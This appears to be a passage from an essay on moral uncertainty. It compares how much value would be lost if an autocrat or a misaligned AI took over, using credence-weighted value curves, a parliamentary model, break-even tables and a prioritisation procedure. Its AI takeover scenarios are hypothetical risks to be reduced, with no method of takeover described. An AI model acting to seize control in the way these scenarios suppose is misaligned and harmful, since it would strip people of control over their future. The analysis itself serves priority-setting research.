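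### Whether linear value should dominate

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that linear views should carry more weight than views with a ceiling, at least when every option is better than extinction. The gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view under the two methods they find most plausible, equal variance and pairwise comparison. Their conclusion is tentative, because moral views are hard to compare and the two methods still give different answers about which option is better.

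The danger is that a view can decide the comparison even when it gets almost no credence. With a multiplier of $2 \times 10^{21}$, a credence in linear value of only 2 in $10^{20}$ would still be enough to determine which ruler is better. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If both views value a life equally, the person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

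Less exotic numbers can have the same effect. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with one on which only people who already exist count. In one of their cases, the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise expect to last another million years, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the other view opposes it. In a case about settling 100,000 planets, the factor is 100 million. Greaves and Ord defend averaging but have some sympathy with readers who see such results as a reason to reject it.

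Doubting a large multiplier does little to stop it from dominating the average. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the multiplier is 1 and gives a 10% chance to 1,000 gets an average of about 101. Greaves and Ord would assign very low credence to versions of a view that arbitrarily inflate all its stakes. This is sensible, but a multiplier based on an agreement between two views isn't arbitrary in the same way.

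One objection to the whole idea of equal influence is that moral theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if a choice matters enormously on one theory, the calculation has to reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention another argument for giving linear value less weight. Before knowing what the universe is like, someone acting for the linear view would want most of its influence to go to worlds where far more value is possible than in ours. If each view has a limited amount of influence to divide among possible worlds, the linear view should have very little in ours. But it's not obvious why an evaluator in the actual world should treat influence as something to be divided this way.

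### Dividing influence in proportion to credence

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea of Nick Bostrom's that avoids a common scale. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before they vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord suggest that delegates should nevertheless bargain as if a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This makes even a small minority worth dealing with.

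A view on which everything is at stake gets no extra delegates, so it can't dominate the outcome. Its delegates can still concede decisions they consider minor in return for support on ones they care about.

For example, suppose an evaluator has equal credence in the linear and saturating curves and is considering two projects. One would double the chance that a misaligned AI leaves people half the universe. The other would halve the chance that it leaves them nothing, by making a small gift more likely. Linear delegates care almost only about the first project, while saturating delegates care much more about the second. If the evaluator can do both projects at half the scale, that is an obvious compromise between the delegates.

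In the parliament, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when there are three views and three options. If the delegates vote on each decision separately, they may also make a series of choices that they all consider worse than another available series. Newberry and Ord note that one vote covering every decision in a person's life would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. The outcome also depends on the rules, and Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* surveys several voting and bargaining methods the parliament could use.

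### The two rulers under mixed credence

In the earlier example with a range of possible shares, the autocrat's future has an expected value of 0.05 on the linear curve and about 1 on the saturating one. The AI's has 0.025 and 0.3. With half credence in each curve and both ends fixed at 0 and 1, the averages are:

$$\text{autocrat: } \frac{0.05 + 1}{2} \approx 0.53 \qquad \text{AI: } \frac{0.025 + 0.3}{2} \approx 0.16$$

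The autocrat's future is about 3.2 times as good, and 97% of the gap comes from the saturating curve. If the linear values are 1,000 times larger, the averages become 25.5 and 12.65. The ratio falls to about two to one, as it is on the linear curve alone, and that curve now accounts for 97% of the gap.

| Linear values multiplied by | Autocrat | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
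| 10 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 12.65 | 2.0 |
| $2 \times 10^{21}$ | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 2.0 |

Each row uses different units, so only the ratios can be compared between rows. The curves contribute equally to the gap when the multiplier is 28.

The autocrat scores higher in every row because he scores higher on both curves. With a fairly small change in the AI's distribution, the result would depend on the choice of scale. If the AI had a 12% chance of leaving half the universe instead of 5%, and still a 70% chance of leaving nothing, its linear value would be 0.06, slightly above the autocrat's. With both ends fixed, the autocrat would still score higher, by 0.53 to 0.18. With the linear values multiplied by 1,000, the AI would score higher, by about 30 to 25.5.

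### Setting priorities between the two risks

Which takeover to work against depends on the value each would destroy and on how much a given effort would lower each risk. Let $k$ be the number of percentage points by which the effort could cut the risk of autocracy for every point by which it could cut the risk of AI takeover. Working on autocracy is better if $k$ is above the break-even point:

$$k^* = \frac{\text{average value lost in an AI takeover}}{\text{average value lost under an autocrat}}$$

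The table gives this break-even point for the same two distributions, assuming 50% credence in each curve. The future with no takeover is worth 1 on both curves, except in rows that list a different value.

| Change to the inputs | $k^*$, both ends fixed | $k^*$, linear values × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.03 |
| Future with no takeover is worth 0.1 on the linear curve | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, but people waste 90% of what either ruler leaves them too | 8.4 | 1.03 |
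| AI's chance of leaving nothing halves, with a billionth more likely instead | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| AI's chance of leaving half the universe doubles | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| Autocrat's chance of leaving half the universe doubles | 1.9 | 1.08 |

The first input to vary is the value of an ordinary future, because it moves the break-even point much more than any assumption about the rulers does. The second is the scale, because it can change which risk to work on. Suppose the effort that would cut the risk of AI takeover by 1 point could instead cut the risk of autocracy by 1.5 points. Someone with that choice should work on AI takeover if both ends are fixed, but on autocracy if the linear values are multiplied by 1,000. Among the assumptions about the rulers, the AI's chance of leaving nothing matters most when both ends are fixed, and each ruler's chance of great generosity matters most when linear value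 dominates.

A practical procedure is:

1. List several possible shares for each ruler, with a probability for each, and estimate the value of the future if neither takes over.
2. Convert every share into value on each curve before averaging, then subtract the result from the value of the future with no takeover.
3. Combine the curves using at least two scales, such as multipliers of 1 and 1,000, and find the break-even point for each.
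4. Compare both break-even points with a realistic guess at $k$. If $k$ is above both, work on autocracy, and if it is below both, work on AI takeover. If it falls between them, the choice depends on how to compare moral views, and dividing the effort is reasonable.

Someone checking an estimate, whether their own or a published one, should look for these errors:

- Mixing baselines, such as comparing Greenblatt's 10–30% of ordinary human control with an autocrat's 5% of the best feasible future.
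- Using a ruler's average share in place of the full range. With half credence in each curve and both ends fixed, this raises the AI's value from 0.16 to 0.51 and almost closes the gap with the autocrat.
- Using the ruler's utility curve to value the future, or the evaluator's value curve to predict what the ruler will do.
- Leaving out harm, especially if value saturates and the evaluator counts goods and bads separately.
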